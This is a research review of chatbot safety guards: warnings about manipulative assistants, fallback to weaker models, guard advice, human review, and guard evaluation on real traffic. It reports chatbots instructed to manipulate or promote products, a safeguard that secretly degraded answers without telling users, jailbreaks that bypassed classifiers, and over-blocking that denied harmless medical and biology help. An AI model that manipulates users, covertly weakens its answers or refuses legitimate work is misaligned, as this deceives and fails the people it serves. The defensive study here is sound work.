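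A real guard would probably do worse, because DISARM did not have to detect anything. Before writing each reply, the model generated a plan naming the tactic and hidden aim, and the interface took its disclosures from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, its agreement with two human annotators was close to chance (kappa 0.01 to 0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so even a careful person would have struggled to produce the same disclosures.

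Smith and colleagues did not test an honest assistant either, so we can't tell whether people who saw the disclosures would have trusted one. Someone who has just read that a chatbot could be manipulative may discount everything it writes, including good advice. People who saw the disclosures rated their intention to act on the advice at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the others, which was a sensible reaction to this chatbot. The researchers also tested the notice, tags and explanations only together, so the opening notice might account for much of the effect.

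### Why an accurate label can fail

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that even accurate warnings may do little. In their experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a large catalogue, most of them with a chatbot's help. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored". When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote these, 61.2% of people chose one. Another group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop that was not statistically significant.

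The labels were always right, so detection errors can't explain this. A more likely reason is that the labels identified the sponsored books without revealing how the chatbot was promoting them. The chatbot praised those books at length, raised doubts about the others and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The warden's notes and DISARM's explanations did describe what the assistant was doing. The stakes may matter too. Readers had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, which were chosen at random and so were on average as good as the rest.

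Labels that reveal only where a text came from may be weaker still. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such labels in a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans and reported the result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Participants read messages and did not chat with a model.

### How far the thresholds move

A rough estimate of *r* is the assistant's success rate with warnings divided by its success rate without them. This gives 0.46 (30.4 / 65.4) for the warden and 0.75 (53.7 / 71.7) for the dismissable warnings. In the table, these are applied to the earlier worked example, with losses of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false block and 1 for a warning. For the book experiment, the 20% of people who would have chosen a sponsored book by chance are subtracted first.

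| Source of *r* | *r* | Warn from | Block from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.50 | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | 0.46 | 1.9% | 15.9% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 0.75 | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Salvi and colleagues | 0.86 | 7.2% | 9.4% |

The warden's result barely changes the thresholds. With the dismissable warnings, the range of scores at which warning is best shrinks by about half, and with the "Sponsored" labels it almost disappears. Without the correction for chance, *r* for those labels would be 0.91, and warning would never be the best action. DISARM's figure of 0.22 would extend the range to 1.3–28%, but no guard that has to read the text for itself has come close to that figure.

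The same correction would lower the first two estimates. If 15% of people would have made the choice the manipulative assistant promoted anyway, the warden's *r* would be 0.31. The experiments also count manipulative replies that the guard missed, whereas *r* in the formula applies only to texts with a warning. The Watchdog classifier missed about 13% of the scripted dark patterns. If the warnings had no effect on those, *r* for the rest would be 0.71. With only 30 people in each group, the data are consistent with values from roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

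Even precise figures would be hard to compare, because the experiments measured different things. One counted a single decision at the end of each conversation, and another averaged ten small choices. DISARM measured change in belief, and someone whose belief moves 15 points may never act on it.

The worked example also favors warnings, because its penalty of 1 covers the reader's time and annoyance but not the good advice that people reject because of a false alarm. The warden's 8.6-point effect on honest conversations suggests that rejecting good advice may be the larger harm.

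### Repeated warnings

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so none shows whether warnings still work after a month. Research on computer security gives reason to doubt that they do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings more when they interrupted another task.

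Generic notices are probably the most likely to be ignored. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that readers can stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every AI answer, whatever the topic or risk. It adds that they may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty, and so trust the answer more.

People will tire of warnings faster if more of them are false. In the Watchdog experiment, more than a third of the replies were manipulative, and about two thirds of the alerts were correct. If only 1% of replies were manipulative, the same classifier would flag nearly a quarter of all replies, and about one alert in 27 would be correct, so few people would keep reading the alerts.

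The worked example requires an 11% reduction in harm. The dismissable warnings would fall below that if they lost a little over half of their effect, and the warden would if it lost about four fifths.

Smith and colleagues changed their design of DISARM after 12 interviews about an early version. People found repeated warnings burdensome and rarely used a detailed panel that stayed on screen. The final version interrupts the user only once and then relies on small tags. This seems sensible, but it is unknown whether people would still look at the tags after many conversations.

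### Distrust of honest text

Warnings might also make people distrust AI in general, though the only direct evidence from these chat experiments is mildly reassuring. DISARM's participants rated AI assistants on four measures of trust before the conversation and again after learning that the chatbot had manipulated them. On three of the measures, trust fell by similar amounts with and without disclosures. The fourth, belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests at heart, fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7 with disclosures and hardly changed without them.

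Most other evidence concerns news and social media. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a narrower effect. People judged labelled content to be less accurate but did not become more worried about misinformation in general.

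One possible explanation is that a label on one item gives people less reason to doubt everything else. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* draws a similar distinction for search engines, and cautions that banners covering a whole page of results may backfire. If chat works the same way, a warning about one reply should make people doubt accurate replies less than a standing notice that the assistant may be manipulative would.

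In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that labeling science posts as AI-written made correct ones seem less credible and false ones more credible. The label gave readers no information about whether the posts were accurate, which is what they needed to know.

More specific wording helps, at least on social media. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "Manipulated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. But stronger wording will also do more damage when the guard is wrong.

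### Whether unflagged text seems safer

People who see warnings on some texts may assume that the rest have passed a check. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 German Instagram users, who judged whether the events in 12 Instagram-style posts had really happened. Six of the posts had images that were AI-generated or altered with AI. Two groups saw labels on three of these six, and a third group saw no labels. The labels made the labelled images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by about a fifth as much.

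*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which also used social media images, found a more worrying version of the effect. When some posts had AI labels, people found false claims more believable if they came with unlabelled, human-made images. The images were correctly left unlabelled, but the missing label was not evidence that the claims were true. A guard that checks only for dangerous instructions could mislead people in the same way if they took the lack of a warning to mean that a reply was free of manipulation.

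If the German result applied to chat, each miss would cancel a fifth of the benefit of one correct warning. The net benefit of a guard with 80% recall would fall only slightly, from 80% to 76% of a perfect guard's. With 27% recall, like the first manipulation detector that Pi and colleagues tried, it would fall to about 12%. Below about 17% recall, the warnings would do more harm than good.

The effect could be smaller in chat, where warnings should be much rarer than labels were in the German study and their absence less noticeable. It could also be larger if people rely on the guard. Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and someone who trusts a warden that much may stop checking the assistant's advice when no warning appears.

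## Blocking, falling back to a weaker model, and human review

A warning leaves the decision to the reader, which is too risky when a single answer could help someone build a weapon. Blocking removes that risk but also denies answers to some people with harmless questions. Some operators therefore switch to a weaker model, tell the model writing the reply what the guard flagged, ask for a missing fact, or have a person decide.

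### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model could give real help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology, so if its classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In biology, the classifiers blocked almost everything, which Anthropic explained in August was deliberate. Harmful and beneficial requests can look alike, since making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months, and missing a harmful request could have been catastrophic.

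Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but the classifiers block anyway. A wide margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, which may unlock only requests inside the margin.

Fallback makes a wide margin more affordable because harmless users still get an answer. Let *F* be the loss to a harmless user who gets the weaker model's answer, *M* the cost of a miss, and *s* the share of the harm that remains when the weaker model answers a harmful request. Fallback is then better than letting the stronger model answer when the probability of harm exceeds

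*F* / (*F* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

In the earlier worked example, a miss has a loss of 100 and a false block a loss of 10, so blocking is better than continuing when the probability of harm is above 9%. If fallback has a loss of 2 for a harmless user and leaves a tenth of the harm, it is better than continuing above about 2%. If a miss is a thousand times worse, the fallback threshold drops to about one in 45,000. An operator using those losses would send nearly every biology question to the weaker model, except those the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless.

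### How often users got the weaker model

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so this average is a poor guide to how often a biology student would trigger them.

One user's test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked nothing in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, because each subject had so few questions. Anthropic has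 also changed the classifier since the test.

Fallback also made Fable 5 hard to score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the testing company Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about two fifths of the correct answers in the first case. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

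Each way of counting matches what some users got. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, so their users got the blended result. Developers who reached the model through Anthropic's programming interface got refusals unless they had set up fallback. The high blended score also suggests that fallback does little harm on exam questions, which Opus 4.8 answers well. Someone designing a new protein would lose much more, because the fallback is meant to withhold the stronger model's advantage in that kind of work.

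### Hidden and visible intervention

Some users complained about false alarms. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". But the angriest complaints were about a safeguard users could not see.

Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, the safety document published with the model, that the model would give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The original passage, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics argued that a tool should either do what users ask or tell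 them that it won't.

Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible. Its *System Card* (2026) now describes a fallback to an Opus model for these requests too. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because attackers can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so the company could release it quickly with very few false alarms.

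Hiding an intervention makes probing harder, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. But it also makes each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may think it is the best the model can do and build on it. Someone who believes this has no reason to reword the request, try another model or report a mistake. The operator loses the reports that would reveal these errors, and outsiders can't check whether false alarms really are rare.

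### Why 85% fewer fallbacks does not settle the question of misses

Anthropic both tightened and loosened its safeguards over the summer. The model went offline on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

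In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions for Fable 5.1 in September, which may be the same improvement.

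A drop in fallbacks shows that the classifier is flagging fewer requests, but not which ones it has stopped flagging. Suppose 100,000 biology requests a week fell back before the update, 50 of them from people planning harm, and 15,000 a week fall back afterwards. Those 15,000 could include all 50 harmful requests, or 30, or none. The total could be 15,000 in each case because nearly all the requests are harmless.

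Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate. Its description suggests that the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, which need not cause more misses. The description also suggests that Anthropic narrowed the safety margin, so a weak jailbreak may now be more likely to elicit harmful content. Finding out whether misses rose would require running both classifiers on the same harmful requests, including jailbreaks.

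### What users see and how they can contest a block

When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the reply. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now takes over flagged requests about biology and frontier AI development, and Opus 4.8 takes over those about hacking. The weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

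Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. The cause of the flag may be hard to find, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user can therefore lose access to Fable because of text that someone else wrote.

People who use the model through another company's app may not learn about a switch. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how fallback worked for developers at launch. If a classifier stopped a reply partway through, the app received a marker and Opus continued from the partial text. If the block came before the first word, a streamed reply began with Opus's answer. The developer then had to check the usage record to learn of the switch, and decide whether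 to tell the user.

Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning don't fall back to a weaker model, because competitors could use that reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives examples for its Opus models. Users can't ask for the reasoning word for word, but they can ask "why did you do that?" Opus models also have their own safeguards, so a request that falls back to one may still get no answer.

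How strict these safeguards are depends on what each model can do. Opus 5.5 passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, which doesn't pass any biology requests to a weaker model because Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous research than Opus 5.5. In the cost rule, *M* is smaller for a model that could add less to an attacker's abilities.

Users who think a block is wrong can press "Send feedback", and Anthropic uses these reports to refine its classifiers. Security professionals and life-science organisations can also apply to verification programmes for access with fewer restrictions. A student with a blocked homework question can only reword it, accept the weaker model's answer or send feedback. A false block can also cost the user money. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before any output, but it now charges for those blocked under biology, reasoning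 extraction and frontier AI development. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks and that these categories have its lowest false-positive rates.

### When a block replaces a better refusal

Falling back to a weaker model works when only the stronger model has the dangerous capability. It is less useful when someone asks about suicide or poisoning, because the weaker model may still be able to provide harmful information and may be worse at responding with care.

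In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small guard screened 1,100 dangerous medical requests before they reached a Llama model. Adding the guard reduced the share of requests that got unsafe replies from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for safe helpfulness, which rewards replies that withhold dangerous details and still give sound medical guidance, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100.

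The guard blocked 1,085 of the requests, but only about 16 of those blocks prevented an unsafe reply. In nearly all the other cases, the model would have refused and explained why, or directed the person to a doctor. The fall in helpfulness is partly due to how it was measured, since a fixed refusal contains no medical guidance. A block message with a crisis line or poison-control number would probably do better. Early blocking would be easier to justify for a less safe model, such as OpenBioLLM-8B, which gave unsafe replies to 61.8% of the same requests.

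The guard also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, including one about relieving severe breathing distress in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

An operator could avoid some of this damage by screening the reply instead of the request, since the model's own refusals would then usually reach the user.

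### Giving the guard's concern to the writing model

The guard can also influence the reply without blocking it. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the guard labels a prompt and writes a short explanation of any concern. The system puts the explanation before the user's prompt, and the model answers under its usual rules. Given a request for erotic writing, the model might then write a romantic scene without explicit detail, whereas an ordinary guard would have triggered a fixed refusal.

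The advice also covers harmless prompts that a model is likely to handle badly, such as ones with distorted spelling or requests for live weather data that it cannot access. An automated judge rated GPT-4o-mini's reply better with the advice than without it 63% of the time for distorted prompts and 69% of the time for prompts that tested honesty about the model's limits. When GPT-4o wrote the advice, however, the judge rated the reply without advice better 59% of the time for distorted prompts, so poor advice can make replies worse.

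These comparisons used only harmless prompts, so they don't show that advice prevents harm. The guard correctly identified 86% of harmful prompts in a separate test, so about one in seven would have reached the model without a suitable note. A jailbroken model might also ignore the note. Advice therefore seems best suited to borderline requests where a careless answer would do limited damage, and it seems a poor substitute for blocking help with weapons.

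The method increased the average response time by about 3% when 1% of prompts were harmful, and by 8% to 10% when 10% were. Responses take longer because the model has to process the prompt again with the advice.

Changing the prompt was also one of the methods in Fable 5's hidden safeguard, though Anthropic used it to make replies less useful, not to improve them as Huang and colleagues do. In both cases the user may not know why the answer changed, so an operator who uses advice should consider showing that advice to the user too.

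### A known hazard and a missing fact

Sometimes neither the guard nor the model has enough information to decide. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, trained a guard called JudiAct to choose among four actions:

- *Allow* gives ordinary help.
- *Warn* gives limited help with a necessary warning.
- *Review* asks for clarification or verification first.
- *Refuse* withholds help that the rules prohibit.

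Suppose someone sends a photo of a burning corridor and asks where the lift is. The fire is a known hazard, so the assistant should warn them not to use the lift and help them get out. If they ask whether to use an extinguisher with an illegible label, the assistant needs to know what the extinguisher contains, and a general warning about fire would not supply that information.

Two people independently chose an action for each of 27,819 requests and proposed answers, and they agreed on 85.5%. Much of that agreement came from easy cases that both marked "allow". For each action, the table shows how often they agreed when at least one of them chose it, calculated from the published counts. It also gives F1 scores for JudiAct and the general-purpose model that He and colleagues built it from.

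| Action | Annotators agreed | JudiAct, requests | JudiAct, answers | Original model, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 87% | 82.9 | 90.3 | 71.7 |
| Warn | 50% | 76.2 | 67.7 | 6.2 |
| Review | 60% | 61.3 | 46.3 | 27.4 |
| Refuse | 70% | 80.8 | 80.5 | 70.1 |

When one annotator thought a warning was right, the other chose something else half the time, most often "allow". Only 2% of disagreements were between "allow" and "refuse". People agree fairly well on the extremes and much less on the actions in between. JudiAct learned from labels that additional people had checked and settled by vote, so its scores can exceed the agreement between the first two annotators. It was still poor at recognising when a proposed answer needed verification.

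The effect on the replies people would receive was smaller. He and colleagues put several guards in front of the same model and averaged safety and usefulness scores over nine public test sets. The average was 72.3 without a guard, 78.9 with JudiAct and 77.5 with the best guard that could only allow or refuse. Another guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, scored higher than JudiAct on suppressing risky replies (92.7 against 86.2) but much lower on the tests of helpfulness and context (47.8 against 69.8).

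He et al. designed JudiAct for images combined with text, so its scores are weak evidence about screening text alone. It had an F1 of 82.4 on the requests in WildGuard's text-only test set, compared with 89.2 for a Qwen3Guard model of the same size. It also took about 4.5 seconds per check in a small timing test, which would be a noticeable delay in a chat.

The distinction between a hazard and a missing fact carries over to text. If someone asks about taking two medicines that are known to interact, the assistant can answer with a warning, but if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the assistant should first ask for the child's weight. The same applies to manipulation. When a hotel's assistant writes that only two rooms are left, the system can check the booking records before showing the message. A warning that the message might be manipulative wouldn't tell the guest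 whether the claim is true.

### Human review

JudiAct's "review" action may get the missing fact from the user or a database, so it doesn't necessarily involve a human reviewer. Human review can help with cases that depend on context, but it is slow. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day and sends 0.5% of them to reviewers, who spend two minutes on each. Those 5,000 replies would take about 167 hours to review, so the service would need about 21 people working eight hours a day without a break.

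Users also have to wait for a reviewer to become free. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, the average wait before a two-minute review is 8 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 38 minutes at 95%. Few people would wait that long for a chatbot's reply, so human review before release suits actions that can wait, such as an agent's request to delete files, better than live conversation.

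In a chat, the system can block the reply or switch to a weaker model while the case waits for human review. It can also show the reply and have a person review it later, which is too late to help that user but can reveal attacks and errors. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to identify false alarms. It logs each time a person reads this data.

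More review does not always make a system safer, because tired reviewers may approve cases without reading them properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of cases. Each case beyond that number lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. The table shows results for 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult to judge.

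| Cases before reliability falls | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to review was worse in all three cases. This follows from the simulation's assumption about fatigue. The exact percentages mean little because the simulation did not include real reviewers, who may tire more slowly, recover after breaks or make mistakes from the start.

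Reviewer fatigue can change the best action. In the earlier worked example, a text has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss is 10 for showing it, 9 for blocking it and 6 for warning about it. Suppose review adds a loss of 3 for labour and delay, and the reviewer always passes harmless texts. With a fresh reviewer who catches all harmful texts, the expected loss from review is 3, so review is the best choice. Under the simulation's middle assumption, the reviewer catches 70% of harmful texts by the 40th case, and the expected loss rises to 6, the same as for a warning. From the 65th case, the reviewer catches only 20% and the expected loss is 11, which is worse than showing the text. An operator with more flagged texts than its reviewers can read carefully would do better to save review for the cases where a mistake would be most serious, and use warnings, fallback or blocks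 for the rest.

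## What a test on people's own writing must show

The thresholds and actions in the previous sections depend on a guard's error rates. Most published error rates come from text that researchers or language models wrote for a test, but an operator needs to know how often the guard will be wrong about messages from its own users.

### Templates, models and people

Templates produce test prompts with the least effort. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tried to generate Polish requests about self-harm with a language model to train a guard, but a content filter blocked all but 14 of their 200 attempts. They instead wrote a program that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and settings into sentences. Templates make it easy to fill every category evenly, but a guard can do well on them by learning a few sentence patterns.

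Model-written text is more varied. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardSet-X*, extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies. They had models with little safety training write texts that broke each rule, then rewrite them to comply. The collection has over 100,000 examples, including violations that an operator might wait years to find in its own logs. The harmful examples also help interpret a result for Microsoft's Azure service, which flagged none of the harmless California Bar items in Poly-Guard, apparently an earlier version of the same collection. Azure was flagging almost nothing, since it caught only 0.3% of the harmful legal texts.

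People can write messages that a template is unlikely to produce. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team works. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote a message only in the code, the guard didn't flag it.

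An early test on real messages showed how badly detectors can do on unfamiliar text. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to a public chatbot, of which 7.1% were toxic. At the suppliers' suggested settings, OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective caught 2.7%. The team also trained one small model on several collections. It had an F1 of 28.4 on the chatbot messages when trained on online comments, and 72.1 on half of the chatbot messages when trained on the other half. Some of the improvement must come from learning the standards of the four researchers who labelled both halves.

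Model-written text is sometimes harder to screen than text written by people. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that one guard let through 13.7% of the self-harm queries people wrote, but 56.4% of those its own method generated. So an operator can't correct a result on generated text by subtracting a fixed amount.

Human-written text also stops being a fair test once it is public, because developers use it to build guards. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained their guard partly on real conversations from WildChat. Górski and colleagues had hoped to use a public Polish test, but they found 899 of its 900 items in their training data and dropped it. A team that hadn't checked for this overlap would have reported an excellent score.

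Fresh messages are scarce outside the companies that run chatbots. *Backprompting* (2025) notes that only a few companies hold large collections of real prompts and replies, and that these are proprietary. An operator choosing a guard for its service is better placed than most researchers because it can sample its own logs if its users have agreed. Lin and colleagues removed personal details from their messages and labelled them all themselves to avoid showing private text to hired workers.

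### A fall from 91% to 34%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

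The small sample can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because the margin of error on 145 prompts is only about 8 points. The mix of prompts can't explain it either. Hundreds of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, but Young's overall figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

Young suspects overfitting, meaning the guard learned the patterns of public tests and perhaps the test prompts themselves. But the new prompts also had very different content. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, the writer claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the supplier database. Karne's experiment with blunt and indirect versions of the same requests shows that wording alone can cause a fall of about this size.

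Some of the labels on the new prompts are also debatable. One prompt that Young presents as an attack asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want their chatbot to answer. Young wrote the new prompts for the study and acknowledges that they may be biased towards styles expected to get past guards. To separate overfitting from content, someone would have to write new prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, overfitting would be an unlikely explanation.

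Granite Guardian's small fall is weak evidence in its favor, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones. It judged only 12.5% of harmful prompts to be safe, so for more than a third of them it apparently returned nothing that Young's program could read as a verdict. In 11.1% of its responses it answered the prompt as an assistant would, sometimes writing the harmful content itself. A test should count such failures separately, because the operator has to decide whether the system continues or blocks when the guard returns no verdict.

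### When annotators disagree

Even with fresh text from real users, someone has to decide which messages are violations. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (*Paved with True Intents*, 2026) asked people to relabel 1,275 borderline prompts from WildGuard's data, which other classifiers had rated as 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Where more than one person labelled a prompt, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. If half the prompts were harmful, that would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of prompts, so a guard that matched every new label would score 72% against the original labels.

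Agreement looks much better on a random sample, where most messages are plainly harmless. In a trial on 720 messages, Lin and colleagues' annotators agreed 96.1% of the time. But because only 7.2% of those messages were toxic, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 86.6% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.71, which is good but less impressive than 96%.

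Using language models as annotators doesn't remove the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models disagreed on between 10% and 20% of them. If two guards' scores differ by a few points on a test like this, using a different model to label the replies could easily reverse their ranking.

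Using guards as annotators is risky for the same reason. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard to judge the same replies, and each pair agreed with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.66. On questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of replies and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. A test that relied on ShieldGemma's labels would count almost every reply about fraud as harmless. A majority vote among guards helps when their mistakes differ, but Karne found that guards tend to miss the same indirect requests.

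Labellers disagree for several reasons, which need different remedies. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled. Some people marked a reply as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although their task was to judge only the reply. Clearer instructions would help prevent this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The policy didn't cover this, so its writers need to add a rule.

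People sometimes label the same text differently because their values differ. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. A majority vote would hide this difference, and its result would depend on how many people the operator recruited from each group. One conversation proves little about the groups, but the researchers found many other texts that one group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe.

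One way to keep this information is to train on the share of annotators who object. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did this for a Polish-language guard in *Bielik Guard*, using labels from more than 1,500 volunteers, with seven or eight ratings per text. If 66% of the raters considered a text hateful, they trained the guard to give it a hate score of 0.66. An operator could use such scores, for example, to block texts that nearly everyone considers a violation and attach a warning to those that divide people.

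This approach has two problems. The share of annotators who object is not the probability of harm that the cost rule requires, because a remark that only a tenth of raters recognise as a threat may still be one. Careless labels also count towards the share as if they were opinions. Wróbel and colleagues don't report the usual agreement statistics, arguing that these assume a single correct label, but leaving them out makes it harder to notice annotators who misunderstood the task. Operators can avoid this problem by storing every individual label and checking a sample of the disputed texts. They can then report a guard's errors separately for texts on which nearly all annotators agreed and texts on which they were divided.

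Labels can also be right under one policy and wrong under another. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check the labels in ten public test sets against their own policy. Both models rejected the original label for about 16% of items, mostly ones originally labelled harmful. Removing those items raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's average F1 on requests from 69.0 to 86.2, a bigger change than the gap between most competing guards. The same two models were also scored in the comparison, so the filtered scores may favour them.

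*GLiGuard* examines some of its guard's errors, finds many of the labels debatable, and concludes that the guard's true false-positive rate is lower than the published one. But rechecking only the errors can raise a guard's score, never lower it. A fair check would also include a sample of the verdicts that matched the labels, since some of those labels will be wrong too.

### Precision on real traffic

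The rate of violations depends on where the messages come from. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 2.9% in *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms. When *WildChat* (2024) added a second detector, the share flagged by at least one of them rose to 10.46%. These figures count flagged messages rather than confirmed violations, and nearly nine in ten of OpenAI's flags in WildChat were for sexual content. The operator of a tax-advice chatbot would learn little from them about how common violations are on its own service.

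Wróbel and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of guards on ordinary traffic. They tested several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts. Annotators then checked every prompt that at least one guard had flagged, judging each guard by its own policy. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts flagged | Violations among them | Precision |
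|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, current version | 0.1 billion | 85 | 66 | 77.7% |
| Bielik Guard, earlier version | 0.1 billion | 110 | 74 | 67.3% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 0.1 billion | 206 | 65 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 323 | 44 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 581 | 66 | 11.4% |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each found 66 violations of their own policies, but Bielik Guard raised 19 false alarms and Qwen3Guard raised 515. Qwen3Guard's false alarms aren't explained by its broader policy, which has nine categories to Bielik Guard's five, because any flag that was correct under that policy counted as correct.

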